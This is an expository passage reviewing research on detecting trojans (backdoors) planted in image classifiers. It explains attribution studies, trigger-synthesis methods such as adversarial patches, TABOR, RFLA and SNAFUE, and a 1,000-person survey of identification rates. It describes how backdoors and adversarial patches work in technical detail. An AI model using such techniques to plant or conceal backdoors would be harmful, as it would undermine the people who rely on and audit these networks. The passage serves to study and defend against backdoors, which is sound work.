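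In the 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw photographs of four dog breeds at a time, with the network's predictions and an attribution map for each. The maps were made with saliency, integrated gradients, or SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over many slightly noisy copies of a picture. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the network for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

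One network had a planted fault that made it rely on backgrounds. Its median rating was lower than the sound network's with saliency (2 versus 4) and SmoothGrad (2 versus 4), but the same with integrated gradients (3). Ratings for the faulty network varied widely, and some participants still recommended it.

Participants' reasons are more informative than the medians. For all three kinds of map, most people who rated the background-reliant network said that the map did not highlight the part of the image they expected. They had noticed the symptom, as the defence predicts, but they rejected this network less firmly than those with other faults. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that a method that can diagnose a false signal may not lead to reliable decisions.

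Participants mostly didn't use the maps when they firmly rejected a network. They gave networks trained on wrong labels median ratings of 1, 2 and 1, and also rejected a network whose top layer had random weights. In both cases they overwhelmingly relied on the predictions, which were visibly wrong. The maps would have been little help here anyway. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps from a network trained on correct labels with maps from one trained with 10% of the labels flipped. For the mislabelled pictures, the two networks' maps were very similar, scoring 0.73 to 0.99 on the similarity index.

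The dog breeds may have made it too easy to ignore the maps, since somebody who can recognise a beagle doesn't need a heat map to see that "poodle" is wrong. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that people might behave differently in a field they know nothing about. They might also behave differently when testing for a trojan, because the network's predictions on ordinary photographs look fine and give them no visible mistakes to rely on. Once they have a stamped photograph, however, the network's label is as visibly wrong as "poodle" for a beagle.

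In the larger 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues first checked that their faulty networks really were faulty. They added the signal to pictures that a network did not already assign to the affected class and counted how often the network switched to that class. They counted a network as faulty if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every signal and every class. This switching rate is almost the same as a trojan's success rate, and all four patch trojans in the 2023 study would exceed the 85% threshold.

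Adebayo and colleagues found that attribution methods did reasonably well by computed measures when the signal was present in the picture. The methods could detect a hospital tag or a distinctive striped pattern, but did less well with a blurred background. In the 2023 study, Casper and colleagues describe their results as corroborating earlier findings that attribution methods struggle with debugging. The earlier work supports this for people's decisions and for signals nobody has thought to include, but less so for a visible signal already in the picture, which is what the trojan test used. Adebayo and colleagues used the visual similarity index rather than correlation, so the two sets of results are not strictly comparable.

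The 200 participants in the human part of the study used the same 1-to-5 scale. About half had trained a machine-learning model before, and 74% had interacted with one. The attribution maps came from SmoothGrad, and a control condition showed only the network's predictions. The 2020 study, as described, had no such control. The researchers found no evidence that the maps helped even the participants they had warned about possible false signals.

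That last result is the most direct evidence against the defence. These participants knew what sort of thing to look for, so a partial or messy map should have been enough to confirm the suspicion. Adebayo and colleagues still see a use for attribution in checking a specific suspicion. They advise the user to obtain pictures that contain the suspected signal and compute the map for the class it is thought to cause, but someone who can do that already has a good idea of the answer.

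*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a reply from the same year, disputes the negative conclusion. According to its subtitle, some explanations "may be effective" for detecting unknown false correlations. It proposes a way to compare attribution with other kinds of explanation on one scale. Adebayo and colleagues had not done this, since they used a different statistic for each kind. But such a computed score measures whether explanations carry a detectable trace of the fault, and a trace that a program can measure may still be too subtle for an engineer to notice in one heat map.

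A large 2021 study by Giang Nguyen and colleagues compared attribution maps with simpler help for both lay people and experts. Casper and colleagues cite it against attribution. Adebayo and colleagues summarise it more mildly, saying that attribution was no more effective than showing the most similar training pictures. On either reading, similar pictures are a simpler option that is at least as good for an engineer who has the training data. In a 2020 study by Ahmed Alqaraawi and colleagues, which Adebayo and colleagues also discuss, LRP maps improved people's understanding of how an image classifier behaved but were of limited use for predicting its output for new pictures.

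These results don't test the strongest version of the defence. Participants in both of Adebayo's studies rated whether to recommend a network, but nobody asked them to name the feature that caused its errors. They also didn't see maps from occlusion, the only method that consistently beat the edge detector. People shown a clean occlusion map might pick out a smiley almost every time.

Participants might identify the trigger just as often without the attribution map, because the stamped photographs and their labels already reveal it. To show that the maps help, an experiment would need participants who see them to do better than a control group that sees only the photographs and labels. If the patches are designed to be easy to recognise, there may be almost no room for improvement. Subtler triggers would leave more room, but a trigger that is hard to see in the photograph may be just as hard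 to see in a heat map.

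## Producing images that may show the trigger

All nine synthesis methods in the 2023 study use optimization. A program repeatedly adjusts an image to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's output is from the chosen output.

A common choice is the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the network's confidence in the target class. This loss is 4.6 at a confidence of 1%, 0.69 at 50% and 0 at 100%. Software computes gradients, as it does for a saliency map, but uses them to adjust the image instead of displaying them.

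Most of the methods fit one formula:

θ* = argmin_θ [ L(f(g(θ)), y) + λR(g(θ)) ]

θ is the set of numbers that the program adjusts, g turns those numbers into an image, f is the network, y is the target class and L is the loss. "Argmin" picks the θ that makes the expression in brackets smallest. R is a regularization term, which penalizes unwanted properties such as speckle, and λ is its weight. The choice of g is called the parameterization.

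If θ is a list of pixel values and there is no penalty, the result is usually noise, because networks can give very high scores to fine pixel patterns that mean nothing to a person. The nine methods differ mainly in how they avoid such patterns.

Casper and colleagues generally made 100 images with each method and kept the 10 with the best loss. The loss measures the effect on the network plus any penalties, so this selection did not involve checking whether a person could recognise anything in the images.

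### Feature visualization

*Feature Visualization* (2017) describes a technique that adjusts a whole image to activate a chosen neuron, without a source photograph or a patch. Casper and colleagues tested four versions, combining two parameterizations with two choices of neuron.

The Fourier version describes the image as a sum of waves. Slow waves give broad areas of light and colour, and fast ones give fine detail, including speckle. The usual implementation scales the waves so that slow ones are easier to change. Suppose the program adjusts θ_k, and the wave with frequency k has amplitude θ_k / k. The gradient for θ_k is then 1/k times the gradient for the amplitude, and the division by k shrinks the resulting change again. If the score is equally sensitive to both amplitudes, a wave with frequency 10 therefore changes 100 times more slowly in plain gradient ascent than a wave with frequency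 1. This reduces speckle, but speckle can still appear because the waves can represent any grid of pixels.

The other parameterization is a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), which Casper and colleagues took from *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018). A CPPN is a small network that draws an image by computing each pixel's colour from its position. *Interactive CPPNs in GLSL* (2018) explains that the optimization changes the network's weights rather than changing the pixels directly. Neighbouring pixels have nearly identical coordinates, so they tend to get similar colours, which makes the image smooth.

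The obvious neuron to visualize is the target neuron, the output unit for the target class. For the smiley trojan, that means finding an image with a high bullfrog score. But a picture of an actual bullfrog also scores high, and nothing in the method favours the smiley over the bullfrog. For the green-star trojan, the image would also have to show something like a wallet.

Casper and colleagues also visualized ten inner neurons for each trojan, in case one of them responded to the trigger. They chose these from the penultimate layer, the last before the class scores. They ran validation photographs through the network, doubled the activation of one neuron at a time, and measured how much the target neuron's activation rose. They selected the ten neurons that produced the largest average increase.

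In a ResNet-50, this procedure reduces to a simple product. The score for the target class is

z = b + Σ wⱼaⱼ,

where aⱼ is the activation of penultimate neuron j, wⱼ is its weight for that class and b is a constant. Doubling aⱼ adds wⱼaⱼ to the score. The average increase is therefore wⱼ times the neuron's average activation over the validation photographs.

This ranking can miss a neuron that responds only to the trigger. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 2 when a smiley is present and 0 otherwise, with a weight of 0.5 for "bullfrog". It would add 1 point to the bullfrog score of any photograph stamped with a smiley. But if only one validation photograph in 1,000 contains anything like a smiley, the neuron's average activation is 0.002 and its average contribution is 0.001. A neuron that responds to pond plants, with an average activation of 0.5 and a weight of 0.02, would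 contribute 0.01 on average and rank well above it. The problem should be smaller for the natural-feature trojans, because some validation photographs do contain forks and apples.

Casper and colleagues used the ready-made library Lucent for feature visualization. The ten images for the inner neurons each show a different neuron, while the ten for a target neuron are repeated attempts to visualize that same neuron. When all ten runs for an inner neuron failed, the researchers used a plain grey square instead.

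### Adversarial patches

An adversarial patch is an image that causes a chosen misclassification when pasted into other pictures. Brown, Mané and colleagues demonstrated this with a printed sticker in *Adversarial Patch* (2017). A network classified a photograph of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put the sticker on the table, the network classified the new photograph as "toaster" with 99% confidence.

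To make a patch, the program looks for

p* = argmax_p E_{x,t,l} [ log Pr(y | A(p, x, l, t)) ],

where A pastes the patch p into a photograph x at location l after a transformation t, such as a rotation. Pr(y | …) is the network's confidence in the target class for the resulting picture. The E means an average over random photographs, locations and transformations, which the program estimates from a new random batch at each step. A patch that works only against a snowy background, or only in the top left corner, does badly on this average.

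Brown and colleagues think such patches work because a photograph may show several things but has only one correct label, so classifiers learn to detect the most prominent item. An optimized patch can be more prominent to the network than any real object. A picture of a real toaster, pasted in the same way, was much less effective than their patches.

For the trojan test, Casper and colleagues started from random pixels and followed the same procedure, with a total variation penalty. Total variation is the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it is high for speckle and low for large areas of even colour. They pasted the patch into random photographs for a universal trojan, and only into photographs of the source class for a class-universal trojan. For example, a patch for the green-star trojan does not have to depict a wallet, because the photographs it is trained on already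 show one.

The toaster sticker worked on networks without any planted trojan. A trojaned network also has similar weaknesses, so optimizing an image for "bullfrog" may produce a pattern that fools the network but is unrelated to the smiley, and would therefore be a wrong answer in the survey.

### TABOR

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *TABOR*, tried to separate planted triggers from such accidental ones. Their method reconstructs a trigger in two parts. A mask M says which pixels the trigger covers, and a pattern Δ gives their colours. The program combines them with a photograph x to make

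x_t = x ⊙ (1 − M) + Δ ⊙ M,

where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The photograph shows through where M is 0, and the pattern replaces it where M is 1. The program adjusts M and Δ together to make the network assign x_t to the target class. It can therefore change the size, shape and position of the trigger, whereas an ordinary adversarial patch has a fixed size and a random position.

An earlier method called Neural Cleanse used the same mask and pattern. Guo and colleagues point out that this kind of search always returns something, even for a clean network. They examined the false triggers it produced for two traffic-sign classifiers, one clean and one trojaned. Some were scattered over the picture or far too large, and some covered the traffic sign itself. Even when the search located the real trigger, the reconstruction could be bigger than the original. TABOR adds four penalties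 to discourage these errors:

R₁ = λ₁E(M) + λ₂E((1 − M) ⊙ Δ)

R₂ = λ₃s(M) + λ₄s((1 − M) ⊙ Δ)

R₃ = λ₅L(f(x ⊙ (1 − M)), y_x)

R₄ = λ₆L(f(M ⊙ Δ), y_t)

R₁ penalizes large triggers. E is the elastic net, which Guo and colleagues define as the sum of the absolute values plus the square root of the sum of squares. R₂ penalizes scattered triggers, where s is the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring values. Both terms also apply to colours outside the mask, which have no effect on the picture and should be zero.

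R₂ is necessary because the elastic net is the same for a solid patch and for scattered dots that cover the same number of pixels. A solid square of 64 by 64 pixels and a mask of 4,096 isolated dots both cover 4,096 pixels, so the elastic net is 4,096 + 64 = 4,160 for each. But the square has 256 places where a 1 meets a 0, so its s is 256, while every isolated dot has four such places, which gives 16,384.

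R₃ blacks out the masked area and checks that the network still assigns the photograph to its correct class, y_x. A mask that hides the traffic sign fails this check. R₄ puts the reconstructed trigger on an empty background and checks that the network assigns it to the target class, y_t. Any part of the reconstruction that does not contribute to the misclassification can then be removed.

The program starts with small penalty weights. It multiplies them all by a fixed factor whenever the reconstructed trigger makes the network misclassify images often enough, and divides them by that factor otherwise.

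R₄ suits universal trojans but conflicts with class-universal ones. A green star on an empty background should not make the network classify the image as an orangutan, because that trojan works only when the image contains a wallet. With a large λ₆, the program would have to change the star until it triggered the trojan without a wallet. Casper and colleagues adjusted the weights for their ImageNet trojans but do not report the values, so the size of this effect is unknown.

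Guo and colleagues also designed TABOR for simple shapes or symbols in the corner of a picture. On ImageNet they tried black squares and the Firefox logo at widths of 20 to 100 pixels. The largest covers about a fifth of a 224-by-224 picture, more than the patches in the 2023 study. Casper and colleagues nevertheless say that the earlier successes were with few-pixel trojans, and that the method had trouble with larger and more complex ones. The evidence seems stronger for trouble with complexity than with size, because TABOR's reconstructions were less faithful to the trigger when Guo and colleagues planted trojans with irregular colour patterns.

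Casper and colleagues first reproduced the original results for small triggers. For the style trojans, they then replaced the learned mask with a uniform one and relaxed the penalties, so that the pattern could affect the whole picture. If the mask has the same value m everywhere, the formula becomes

x_t = (1 − m)x + mΔ.

A uniform mask lays one semi-transparent pattern over every photograph, whereas style transfer redraws each photograph's own contents. For the jelly-bean trojan, the mask can at best overlay the same faint layer of jelly beans on every piggy bank.

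### Making patches with an image generator

In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) tried to make adversarial patches that people could describe. They used BigGAN, a network that turns random numbers and a class label into a realistic picture of that class. Such a patch is a robust feature-level adversary (RFLA), and the 2023 study calls the original method RFLA-Perturb.

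BigGAN builds up a picture through a series of layers. The program runs it partway and adds adjustable numbers δ to the activations of an inner layer. The remaining layers turn the altered activations into a square patch. The program then varies the patch's colours, blurs it, adds noise, rotates it and changes its perspective, all at random. It pastes the result at a random place in a source photograph and runs the classifier. The aim is to find

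δ* = argmin_δ E_{x,t,l} [ L(C(A(x, δ, t, l)), y) + L_reg ],

where C is the classifier, A now covers both generating and pasting the patch, and L_reg collects the penalties. The average is the same one that Brown and colleagues used for their patches. The new element is the generator between the adjustable numbers and the pixels.

After each batch, software carries the loss backwards through the classifier, the pasting, the transformations and the upper layers of the generator until it reaches δ. By the chain rule,

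∂L/∂δ = (∂L/∂patch) × (∂patch/∂δ).

The first factor describes how each pixel of the patch should change to fool the classifier, and a pixel-level method uses only this factor. The second describes how the pixels respond to the generator's inner values. Changing one inner value alters many pixels together, for instance by making an area rounder or redder. The program can therefore change the patch only in ways that the generator can produce. The weights of the generator and classifier stay fixed throughout. In 2021, Casper and colleagues also allowed slight changes to the generator's inputs because these improved the results.

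An effective patch for "bullfrog" might still just show a bullfrog. To prevent this, the 2021 method has optional penalties that disguise the patch:

L_reg = λ₁TV + λ₂L_disc + λ₃H − λ₄L(C′(patch), y)

TV is total variation. L_disc comes from BigGAN's discriminator, a network trained to tell generated pictures from real ones, and is high when the patch looks fake. H is the entropy of the class confidences that a second classifier, C′, produces for the patch on its own. It is low when C′ is confident in a single class, so this term favours patches that look like something definite. The last term is subtracted, which favours patches that C′ does not assign to the target class.

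C′ can be the classifier under attack, but in 2021 Casper and colleagues used separate networks that were harder to fool. Using the attacked classifier would hinder the search for a trojan, because a network trojaned to label smileys as bullfrogs may give a smiley patch that label even on its own. The last term would then push the program away from the correct answer.

The disguises were useful but imperfect. One patch aimed at "pufferfish" clearly depicted a crane (the bird) but had some of a pufferfish's colours and markings, which could become more prominent when the program shrank the patch and pasted it into a photograph. For the 2023 test, Casper and colleagues mention regularization but do not say which of these terms they used.

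In 2021, the researchers compared seven versions of the method, making 250 successfully disguised patches with each. The version that optimized pixels directly, without a generator or disguise penalties, was the least effective at fooling the network.

They also checked whether a person could learn something correct about the network from the patches. When they trained patches to make the network classify bees as flies, the patches contained coloured circles. They guessed that a traffic light might have the same effect and pasted one into a photograph of a bee. The network classified the original photograph as a bee with 55% confidence and the altered one as a fly with 97% confidence. Pasting one natural picture into another like this is called a copy/paste attack.

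The patches depend on the source photographs as well as the target class. Patches that turned traffic lights into flies looked different from those that turned bees into flies, because the source photographs were missing different things. Casper and colleagues found only limited evidence of anything like a traffic light when they used ordinary feature visualization for "fly". A method for revealing class-universal trojans needs to take the source into account.

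### Retraining the generator

RFLA-Perturb produces one patch per optimization, so 100 patches take 100 separate runs. For the 2023 study, Casper and colleagues introduced RFLA-Gen, which changes the generator's own weights. In the notation used above, the program looks for weights φ that minimize

E_{z,x,t,l} [ L(C(A(G_φ(z), x, l, t)), y) + L_reg ],

where z is the generator's random input and G_φ(z) is the resulting patch. The average now also covers z, so the retrained generator should produce a patch that fools the classifier from almost any random input. After training, a new patch takes only one run of the generator, which makes it cheap to produce a large number and keep the best.

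The retrained generator's images can also differ more from those it originally produced. RFLA-Perturb does not change BigGAN's weights, so it keeps everything BigGAN learned about drawing ImageNet classes. Retraining can overwrite some of what BigGAN learned if doing so lowers the loss. Casper and colleagues found that the two methods produced visibly different patches.

The loss as written rewards each patch for fooling the network but does not reward variety, so a generator that drew the same excellent patch every time would score very well. Different random inputs give the patches different starting points, but 100 samples from one retrained generator may be less independent than 100 separate optimizations.

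### SNAFUE: finding natural pictures with the same effect

A patch that seems to show a recognisable object may still fool the network through some other pattern in it. In *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) addressed this by using synthetic patches only to guide a search for real pictures. Their method, Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings (SNAFUE), represents each picture as an embedding, a list of numbers that here consists of the activations of the classifier's penultimate layer.

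The program first makes synthetic patches with a method similar to RFLA-Perturb. In 2022, Casper and colleagues trained 30 patches for each attack and kept the 10 that fooled the classifier most. They penalized patches for resembling the target class but not for looking unrealistic, since realism was no longer required.

The natural candidates came from public image collections: 50,000 pictures from the ImageNet validation set, 100,000 from TinyImageNet, 57,500 from OpenSurfaces and 37,953 from Broden. Casper and colleagues give a total of 265,457, but these numbers add up to 245,453. The 2022 paper also lists the four patch triggers as a fifth source. Including them leaves a gap of exactly 20,000, which suggests an error in the total or in one of the entries.

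The program runs every candidate and every synthetic patch through the classifier and records their embeddings. Let uₖ be the embedding of candidate k, and Vᵢⱼ the activation of neuron j for synthetic patch i. Before comparing the embeddings, the program applies two sets of weights to V.

The weights for the neurons favour those that respond consistently to the ten patches:

wⱼ = 1 − σⱼ / (μⱼ + ε), or 0 if this is negative.

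Here μⱼ is the neuron's average activation over the patches, σⱼ is the standard deviation and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A small example with three patches and three neurons shows the effect:

| Neuron | Activations for the three patches | Mean | Standard deviation | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0, 0, 3 | 1 | 1.73 | 0 |
| C | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

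Neuron A responds equally to all the patches, so it probably reflects whatever makes them work. Neuron B responds to only one patch and is excluded. The embedding of the second patch changes from (4, 0, 2) to (4, 0, 1).

The second set of weights is meant to give successful patches more influence:

hᵢ = (δᵢ − δ_min) / (δ_max − δ_min)

In this formula, δᵢ is the average rise in the classifier's confidence in the target class when patch i is present, with negative values set to 0. If three patches raise the confidence by 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, their weights are 0, 0.5 and 1. The program multiplies each patch's whole embedding by the patch's weight.

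The comparison uses cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction:

Sₖᵢ = (uₖ · vᵢ) / (‖uₖ‖ ‖vᵢ‖),

where vᵢ is the weighted embedding of patch i. In the example, a candidate with activations (4, 0, 1) has a similarity of 1 to the second patch. A candidate with (4, 6, 1) scores only 0.57. Neuron B has no weight in the patch's embedding, but its activation still adds to the candidate's length in the denominator. The neuron weights therefore favour pictures that show the shared feature and little else.

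As printed, however, the formulas give the patch weights almost no effect. Cosine similarity ignores length, so changing a patch's weight from 0.5 to 1 doesn't change its similarity to any candidate. Only the least successful patch is affected, because its weight of 0 removes it from the comparison. If the program follows the formulas, the second-weakest patch influences the search as much as the strongest.

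The program then takes the 300 candidates most similar to any of the synthetic patches, leaving out those for which the classifier ranks the target class among its ten most likely answers. It pastes each of the 300 into 50 source photographs at random places and keeps the 10 that raise the confidence in the target class most. This final screening takes 15,000 runs of the classifier, while testing every candidate this way would take more than 12 million.

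### What SNAFUE finds and misses

Casper and colleagues also tried SNAFUE on a ResNet-18, which is smaller than the ResNet-50 and had no planted trojans. They measured a patch's success rate as the share of source photographs the network assigned to the target class with the patch, minus the share without it. They collected all nine successful ImageNet copy/paste attacks they knew of from earlier work, which people had designed partly by hand. SNAFUE produced working patches for all nine without human help, and in most cases the patches showed features similar to those in the original attacks.

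In a wider search, the researchers used each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes as a source and the five classes the network most often confused it with as targets. Of the 50,000 natural patches from these 5,000 attacks, 3,451 (6.9%) succeeded at least half the time. The best patch succeeded that often in 963 of the attacks, or about 19%.

As a control, they cut patches from the centre of photographs of the target class and screened them in the same way. Of these patches, 10.4% succeeded at least half the time, so SNAFUE's patches were less effective than pictures of the target class itself. This is unsurprising, because SNAFUE's search tries to exclude such pictures. The excluded pictures would also be useless for finding faults, because "fly" is a reasonable label for an image with a fly pasted into it.

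Many of the results were easy to describe. Cats made the network classify envelopes as cartons, and young children made it classify bicycles built for two as tricycles. It also associated black and white birds with killer whales, and red or orange cars with fiddler crabs. The first two look like biases in the training photographs, while Casper and colleagues attribute the others to how the network represents images.

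The method worked much less well when the source and target classes were unrelated. One test paired ten clothing classes with ten traffic classes, such as street signs and fire engines, because clothing often appears with people and a car that overlooks a pedestrian is dangerous. Only one of the 1,000 natural patches succeeded on at least half of the source photographs, although the synthetic patches usually did. The source and target are usually unrelated in the trojan test too, because Casper and colleagues drew the target classes at random. The planted link between trigger and target could make the search easier, but only if the collection contains something close to the trigger.

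Making anywhere from 4 to 64 synthetic patches gave comparable results, probably because the patches were largely redundant. A few patches are therefore enough, but they may all lead to the same weakness and leave others undiscovered. Screening more natural candidates did improve the results.

Casper and colleagues describe five ways in which SNAFUE can fail:

- The collection may not contain the feature at all.
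- The search may miss a feature that is in the collection.
- The chosen pictures may resemble the target class and still get past the filter. For one attack meant to turn hippopotamuses into Indian elephants, the program chose pictures of African elephants.
- The chosen pictures may have nothing visible in common.
- They may have too much in common. One set showed brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass, with no indication of which of these fooled the network.

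In a separate version of the 2023 experiment, Casper and colleagues tested SNAFUE on the trojaned network with the four true patch triggers included among the candidates. SNAFUE returned the true trigger in its top ten for only two of the four trojans, even though it only had to select the trigger from the collection.

The filter may have caused some of these misses. To remove candidates that look like the target class, it discards any image for which the trojaned network ranks that class in its top ten. If the network labels a picture of a smiley "bullfrog" because the smiley is the trigger, the filter discards the picture. Casper and colleagues do not say which two triggers SNAFUE missed or whether the filter had removed them. The same could happen with natural features. The network labels 30.8% of validation photographs with forks as "cicada", and the filter would discard at least these.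 Checking the candidates with a clean network would avoid this problem.

The program returns only pictures, so somebody still has to identify what they share. Casper and colleagues tried using one model to caption each picture and ChatGPT to summarize the captions. This worked for the cats and the children. For the black and white birds, the summary mentioned birds but not their colouring, and for the striped objects it reported no clear common theme.

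### What each method requires

Every method requires access to the network's gradients and a target class to aim at. They differ in what else the user has to supply:

| Method | What the program adjusts | What else it uses |
|---|---|---|
| TABOR | A mask and a colour pattern | Source photographs |
| Fourier, target neuron | Wave coefficients | Nothing |
| Fourier, inner neurons | Wave coefficients | Validation photographs, to choose the neurons |
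| CPPN, target neuron | The weights of a small network | Nothing |
| CPPN, inner neurons | The weights of a small network | Validation photographs, to choose the neurons |
| Adversarial patch | Pixels | Source photographs |
| RFLA-Perturb | A generator's inner values | Source photographs and a trained generator |
| RFLA-Gen | A generator's weights | Source photographs and a trained generator |
| SNAFUE | A generator's inner values, then the choice of natural pictures | Source photographs, a trained generator and a large image collection |

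None of the methods starts from a known example of the trigger. SNAFUE comes closest for the natural-feature triggers, because its collection includes the ImageNet validation photographs, some of which contain forks, apples, sandwiches and donuts. But nobody had marked those photographs as containing triggers, so SNAFUE had to pick them out from a quarter of a million pictures.

Casper and colleagues used two further pieces of knowledge that an engineer with an unfamiliar network would lack. They gave TABOR a different mask for the style trojans, which required knowing the type of trigger. For the class-universal trojans, they gave every method that uses source photographs only those from the correct source class. An engineer who suspected this kind of fault but knew neither class would have 999,000 possible pairs of source and target to check, and most of these methods would need a separate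 set of optimizations for each pair.

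## Surveying people, and what 1,000 of them answered

Each of the nine synthesis methods had produced ten images for every trojan. Casper and colleagues asked 1,000 paid online workers to work out what the images showed. They split the workers into ten groups of 100, each with its own survey. Nine groups each saw the images from one method, and the tenth took a pooled survey with the images from all nine.

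### What the participants saw

Every survey had thirteen questions, one for each of the twelve trojans and an attention check. Each trojan question showed ten images from the method being tested, or ninety in the pooled survey, and offered eight possible answers, one of them the true trigger. In the example question that Casper and colleagues published, participants read that algorithms had made the images, then answered "Which of the 8 images below do they remind you of?" The example doesn't mention a network, a trojan or a target class.

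The attention check used an image that anyone should recognise, and the researchers discarded the answers of people who failed it. Each person could take only one survey. Otherwise, someone who had recognised a clear smiley in one method's images could have looked for it in another method's blurrier ones.

For the patch and style trojans, the eight options were pictures. For the natural features, they were words:

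| Trigger | The other seven options |
|---|---|
| Fork | Car, oven, refrigerator, bowl, laptop, faucet, stapler |
| Apple | Bush, bottle, lettuce, goat, berries, clouds, shoes |
| Sandwich | Salad, pizza, omelette, spaghetti, stir fry, nachos, waffle |
| Donut | Muffin, cake, baguette, cupcake, danish, pie, croissant |

Casper and colleagues wanted the questions to be moderately difficult, so they picked wrong options that resembled the trigger in colour or meaning. The lists still vary a good deal in difficulty. The fork is the only piece of cutlery on its list, so a participant who can make out "some sort of cutlery" will get the answer right. All eight options on the donut list fit the description "some sort of baked thing", so a participant who makes out only that much has a one-in-eight chance of guessing correctly, even though what they saw is true and could be useful to an engineer.

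A difference in results between two triggers therefore means little, but two methods can be compared on the same trigger because every group chose from the same eight options.

### What multiple choice adds and hides

Casper and colleagues had participants choose from eight options instead of describing the images in their own words. With multiple choice, nobody had to decide whether "red ball" counts as an apple, and the rate for guessing was known to be 1/8, or 0.125. The format also made the task easier, because participants only had to notice that an image looked more like an apple than like lettuce, rather than name an apple unprompted. An engineer with an unfamiliar network has no list of candidates, so free description would have been closer to her situation.

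Some correct answers will be lucky guesses. Suppose a share k of the participants recognise the trigger and everyone else picks at random. The identification rate r, the share who choose the true trigger, is then

r = k + (1 − k)/8, which gives k = (8r − 1)/7.

An identification rate of 0.47 would mean that 39% of people had recognised the trigger. A rate of 0.125 would mean that nobody had.

This correction is valid only if people who recognize nothing in the images pick at random, which Casper and colleagues doubt. The surveys had no "none of these" option, so participants had to choose something even when the images looked like noise. The researchers suspect that people then chose based on any slight resemblance they could find. This can produce more or fewer correct answers than random guessing would, depending on the other options.

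Casper and colleagues report no control survey of images from a clean network, which would have measured the problem. They could have aimed the same methods at the same target classes in a ResNet-50 without trojans, then shown people the results with the same eight options. If 30 out of 100 people picked the jaguar's coat for those images, a rate of 0.30 for the trojaned network would be no evidence that the method had found anything.

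The participants' inexperience probably lowered the rates. In the interview with Filan, Casper described them as English-speaking adults from a platform similar to Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and confirmed that the surveys did not explain how the methods work. He expected people who knew the tools to do better. He called this an important gap and said he should add it to the paper, but the conference version doesn't list it among its limitations. He had informally tried a few patch trojans on colleagues and on Filan, who usually got about two out of four.

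Casper concluded that the survey results are "a probable floor, at least on average". That seems right as far as the participants' skill goes, but giving them a list of options raises the rates. An expert who had to name the trigger without a list could do better or worse than these groups did.

### The identification rates

Each number below is the share of a group that chose the true trigger. "Inner" and "target" refer to the neurons that the feature-visualization methods tried to activate.

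| Trigger | TABOR | Inner Fourier | Target Fourier | Inner CPPN | Target CPPN | Adv. patch | RFLA-Perturb | RFLA-Gen | SNAFUE | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley (patch) | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| Clownfish (patch) | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Green star (patch) | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.55 |
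| Strawberry (patch) | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| Jaguar (style) | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Elephant skin (style) | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Jelly beans (style) | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Wood grain (style) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
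| Fork (natural) | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Apple (natural) | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Sandwich (natural) | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Donut (natural) | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| **Mean** | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.49 |

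Averaging the same rates by type of trigger, with four trojans of each type, gives a more uneven ranking:

| Method | Patches | Styles | Natural features | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled survey | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| RFLA-Perturb | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| RFLA-Gen | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| SNAFUE | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| Target CPPN | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
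| Adversarial patch | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Inner CPPN | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| TABOR | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Target Fourier | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Inner Fourier | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Average of the nine methods | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.29 |

The three methods that use an image generator have the highest overall means, but target-neuron CPPN visualization ranks first on patches alone. On natural features, which Casper considers the closest to practical debugging, the generator-based methods score far higher than all the others.

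No method reached a mean of 0.5, which Casper and colleagues treat as one of their main results. The four style trojans are much of the reason. Across the other eight, RFLA-Perturb averages 0.65, RFLA-Gen 0.56, and target CPPN and SNAFUE 0.53 each. A method's overall mean therefore depends on how many style trojans the researchers chose to include, which in this test was four of the twelve.

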